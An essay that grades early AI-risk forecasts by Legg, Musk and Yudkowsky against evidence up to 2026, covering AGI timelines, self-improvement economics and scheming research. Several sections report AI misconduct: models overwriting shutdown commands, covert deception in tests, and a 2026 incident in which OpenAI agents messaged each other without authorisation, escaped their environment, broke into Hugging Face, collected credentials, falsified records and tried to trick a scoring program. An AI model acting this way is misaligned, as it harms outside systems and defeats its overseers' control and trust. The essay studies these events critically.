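In 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to contain them, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Musk had warned about. But the early advocates made many forecasts, which have to be judged separately. Here a forecast counts as borne out if what it described has happened, contradicted if its deadline passed before that happened, and undecided if the deadline is still ahead or the evidence fits either answer.

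### Legg's dates

Legg's best-known forecast, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, can't be judged yet. He told TIME in 2023 that Hinton and Bengio had both thought he was "pretty crazy" for making it, but no longer did.

On 31 December 2011, Legg restated his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. He put its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. If the curve starts on the day he wrote, its median falls around the end of 2026, and there is a 10% chance that human-level AGI arrives after about 2036. In an interview six months earlier, he had given the same 10% chance to dates after 2050. He kept his well-known date of 2028 but now considered a very late arrival much less likely.

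Legg also expected to see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. At the end of 2019 separate programs could do most of these things, but nobody had combined them. The nearest match came in 2022, when Legg's own company presented Gato, a single neural network that could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it didn't process sound. Such a system might have been possible in 2019 with enough effort, but Legg predicted that he would see one, so his forecast was about three years too early.

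Legg has described a test for the "minimal AGI" that he thinks could arrive by 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a system would have to pass a broad set of the cognitive tasks that people typically perform. Teams with full access to the system would then have to search for months without finding a weak point. Legg expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

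AI has improved fast enough to keep the date plausible. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to the podcast presenter Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best models often completed programming tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of harder tasks to give them.

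Wiblin explains why Legg's test is much stricter than METR's. METR's tasks are tidy and easy to check, unlike most work. METR also times people who are new to the code, and an employee who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. At the task length where a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR's rule of thumb is that it always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A team searching for weak points would very quickly find the tasks it never completes.

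Forecasters still disagree widely. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks the changing estimates of 15 people and groups, including Amodei, Hassabis and Bengio, on a scale from 2026 to 2046. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and those surveyed in December 2024 moved the date up to 2042. Legg's date is still earlier than these survey estimates, but it is no longer eccentric.

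### Musk's dates

In November 2014 Musk commented on the website Edge that AI might cause "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. The comment disappeared within minutes, but Business Insider's *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years* preserves the text. His spokespeople later confirmed it was genuine, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

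Musk didn't say what would count as seriously dangerous, but the rest of his comment is about companies trying to stop bad "digital superintelligences" from "escaping into the Internet". If that's what he meant, he was wrong, since nothing like it had happened by November 2024. This kind of accident did happen 20 months later, when OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet, though they weren't superintelligences.

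Musk's private guess of February 2016 is harder to judge. He told colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind didn't create one in that time, but that doesn't show he was wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

Musk's later forecasts were clearer. In 2022 he said that AGI would probably exist by 2029, and critics writing in Fortune (2022) offered to bet him $500,000 that it wouldn't. That forecast is still undecided. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, Fortune (2024) reported. When asked the following month how long AGI would take, he answered, "Next year." By December 2025 he had contradicted that date, saying that xAI might achieve AGI as soon as 2026, according to Gizmodo (2025). By then he also had xAI to promote, which gave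 him a reason to choose early dates.

Yudkowsky's early dates failed too. He had wanted a seed AI by 2010. A reader quoted in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong discussion of the Edge comment, recalled a 2002 interview with Yudkowsky. In it, he reportedly said he had once expected the Singularity between 2008 and 2015, and gave 2005 to 2020 as a cautious range. This account is second-hand, but it fits the plan he published in 2000.

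### Who improves the machines?

Yudkowsky expected an AI to redesign itself and surpass its makers. Legg expected the people who understood the first human-level AI to scale it up before the AI took over that work. Nobody can test either forecast until someone builds such an AI. But AI already does part of the work of AI research, so economists can estimate how much it helps.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code. But an intelligence explosion would require better AI to speed up AI research as a whole by enough to keep the acceleration going. Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of that research, and that it takes up less of the staff's time as machines do more of it.

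Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how much is enough. Their model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find the next improvement, which usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds improvements faster. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and chips held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

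*s + c × r > 1*

where *s* is the strength of the first loop, *c* is how much better algorithms raise AI's capability, and *r* is how much that capability speeds up the search for new algorithms. The total does the same job as the exponent *a* in the equation that separated Hanson from Yudkowsky. If *s* were 0.3, *c* 0.8 and *r* 0.5, the total would be 0.7, and progress would slow down unless people kept adding chips or staff.

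Cunningham and colleagues compared the model with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

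They also dispute Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, because even machines that did all the research might not have enough chips to run their experiments.

The pace of progress won't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback rather like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. When the number is above 1, each improvement more than replaces itself by leading to further improvement. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1.

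The evidence so far fits Legg's view better than Yudkowsky's. Large teams made AI capable by adding chips, data and better methods, and AI has only begun to help with that work. Yudkowsky's original plan for a seed AI seems to have been wrong about how AI would reach its present level. His main claim, about an AI that can redesign itself completely, is untested because nobody has built one.

### Do models deceive people?

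Instrumental convergence predicts that a capable agent may resist shutdown and deceive people who could correct it. By 2025 several research groups had reported such behaviour in language models. In one experiment, models received an instruction to shut down while solving maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe that experiment and others but doubt how much they prove. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then reported impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through his recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been cueing the animal without realising it. Similarly, some AI researchers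 had told a model that nothing mattered except its goal, then reported it as scheming when it took an unethical action to reach that goal. Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI can scheme, but want proper control conditions and less reliance on anecdotes.

A study published two months later went some way towards this. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then compared each model's behaviour before and after training on 26 evaluations, which different researchers had built independently of the training tasks.

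| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. This may be because models often recognise when they are being tested. To check this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added them. The training had also made the models better at recognising tests, so the figures in the table may be too optimistic.

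These results support a weak form of the warning, since models sometimes deceived people without being asked to. They don't show that a model is protecting a lasting goal. Bostrom's hypothetical agent, which behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, would pass these tests, but so would a model that had simply learned the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the two look the same from the outside. Its researchers tried to tell them apart by reading the models' reasoning, but Summerfield and colleagues note that experts dispute whether such text reveals how a model reached its answer.

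### What happened in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, with their usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They shared ways of reaching the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems.

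*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days the three spent at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours the agents had found a general way to cheat, and their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the cheat. OpenAI's version of that program didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so this effort gained them nothing. In July the attack had looked like an ordinary search for answers, and Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

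The incident resembles the problem Wiener warned about, because OpenAI wanted an honest measurement but its agents pursued a high score. It also supports part of the idea of instrumental convergence, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

The investigation offers no support for the popular idea of a machine determined to keep itself running. Agents recruited "sacrificial" colleagues, which ended their own runs to find out how the scoring program would respond. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, since an agent has no reason to keep running if stopping serves its goal better. Agents also falsified some of their records, apparently to fool the scoring program, but the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nobody has shown that any of them had a goal that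 lasted beyond the test. The investigators looked almost entirely at a single week, using data that OpenAI supplied.

The early advocates mostly imagined a single machine with a fixed goal, but these agents adopted goals from one another. OpenAI lists this as one of four causes, along with cheating for reward, persistence at apparently impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. One agent paused over an attack it had described as unauthorised, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

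Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over whether people would notice such trouble in time. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related fault in early July didn't realise what the board was for. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a visible warning is useless unless somebody understands it. Hanson could answer that the failure happened while AI was still weak enough for people to stop it, and that OpenAI made repairs afterwards. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

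### Do machines that understand our values act on them?

Yudkowsky's early work relied heavily on the claim that human values are hard to describe to a machine. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, critics have argued that language models are evidence against this claim. Someone who asks a present-day model whether Yudkowsky's example of a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces would make anyone happy will get the answer no, with an explanation.

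MIRI's researchers reply that they never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand us. They distinguish what a machine believes from what it prefers. If a machine is wrong about the strength of steel, its bridges will fall down and it can correct the belief, but nothing similar corrects a preference.

The more careful critics accept that distinction. They say developers once had no usable description of human values but now have a fairly good one inside every large language model, which they can use to judge another system's behaviour. They seem to be right, and this contradicts the more pessimistic passages of Yudkowsky's early work. But a system rewarded for pleasing a judge will look for the judge's mistakes, as OpenAI's agents did when they spent days studying a scoring program. A system might exploit an imperfect description of human values in the same way.

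The recent evidence on whether machines act on what they understand is mixed. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then added that its goal was to get a solution. It could evidently state the rule, but it weighed its goal against it. In the experiment with Apollo Research, teaching o3 to reason about a set of rules reduced its covert actions by about 97%. Developers can therefore make a model act largely on what it understands, at least when it may suspect a test. It is not yet known whether this would work with a model far more capable than its developers.

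### Legg's fear of an arms race

Legg feared in 2011 that mainstream worry about AI would come with secret panic and an arms race. AI companies are now racing each other and spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing.

The race Legg predicted has happened, but mostly not for the reason he gave. Google rushed out its answer to ChatGPT because it feared losing business, and it did so before Hinton resigned to warn the public. Fear of AI had contributed earlier by leading to the founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic, but that was the open worry of a small group. When the worry became mainstream, some of it worked against the race. In 2026, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which called for an international effort to manage the speed of development. Governments may have panicked in secret, but outsiders can't check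 that.

### Which forecasts could have failed?

Musk's warning of "something seriously dangerous" was so vague that it would have been hard to prove wrong. When LessWrong readers discussed it in 2014, one said he would count it as true if AI took 10% of jobs, or merely became better than people at captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Another pointed out that the phrase could cover anything from a brief stock-market crash to the end of the human race.

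| Forecast | Deadline | Grade | Precise enough to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: the Singularity (second-hand report) | 2020 at the latest | Contradicted | Yes |
| Legg: a proto-AGI | End of 2019 | Contradicted, by about three years | Yes |
| Legg: 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Undecided | Partly |
| Musk: something seriously dangerous | 2019, or 2024 at most | Contradicted on the likeliest reading | No |
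| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Contradicted | Yes |
| Musk: AGI | 2029 | Undecided | Yes, with an agreed test |
| Yudkowsky: AI redesigns itself and leaves its makers behind | None | Undecided | No |
| Legg: people scale up the first human-level AI | None | Undecided, though early evidence favours it | Partly |
| Omohundro and Bostrom: agents gather resources and resist shutdown | None | Partly borne out | Partly |
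| Yudkowsky: a machine can understand our values and not act on them | None | Undecided for very capable machines | No |
| Legg: mainstream worry brings an arms race | None | Race borne out, cause mostly not | No |

All the forecasts in the table whose deadlines have passed were wrong, and the ones that look good had no deadline. Critics can fairly say we should expect this if the advocates' successes were due to vagueness. But it is also usually easier to say what will go wrong than when. Wiener, for example, described the fault in OpenAI's test 66 years before it happened, though he gave no date for his bottle factory.

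Neither outcome would prove Legg's 50% forecast wrong, but it can still turn out better or worse than someone else's. Suppose a sceptic in 2011 had given human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028. If it arrives by then, Legg will have given that outcome five times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only 1.8 times the probability Legg did.

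Even careful forecasters find it difficult to judge whether their predictions came true. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence published predictions about what AI would be able to do that year, including that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. A few months later, the forecaster decided that this prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the answer ambiguous (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

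Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone isn't in the table because a grade would mean little. If the claim is right, nobody will survive to confirm it. Our survival so far is very weak evidence against it, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Better evidence would come from systems that keep the goals their developers intended as they grow more capable, including when they have no reason to think anyone is testing them.
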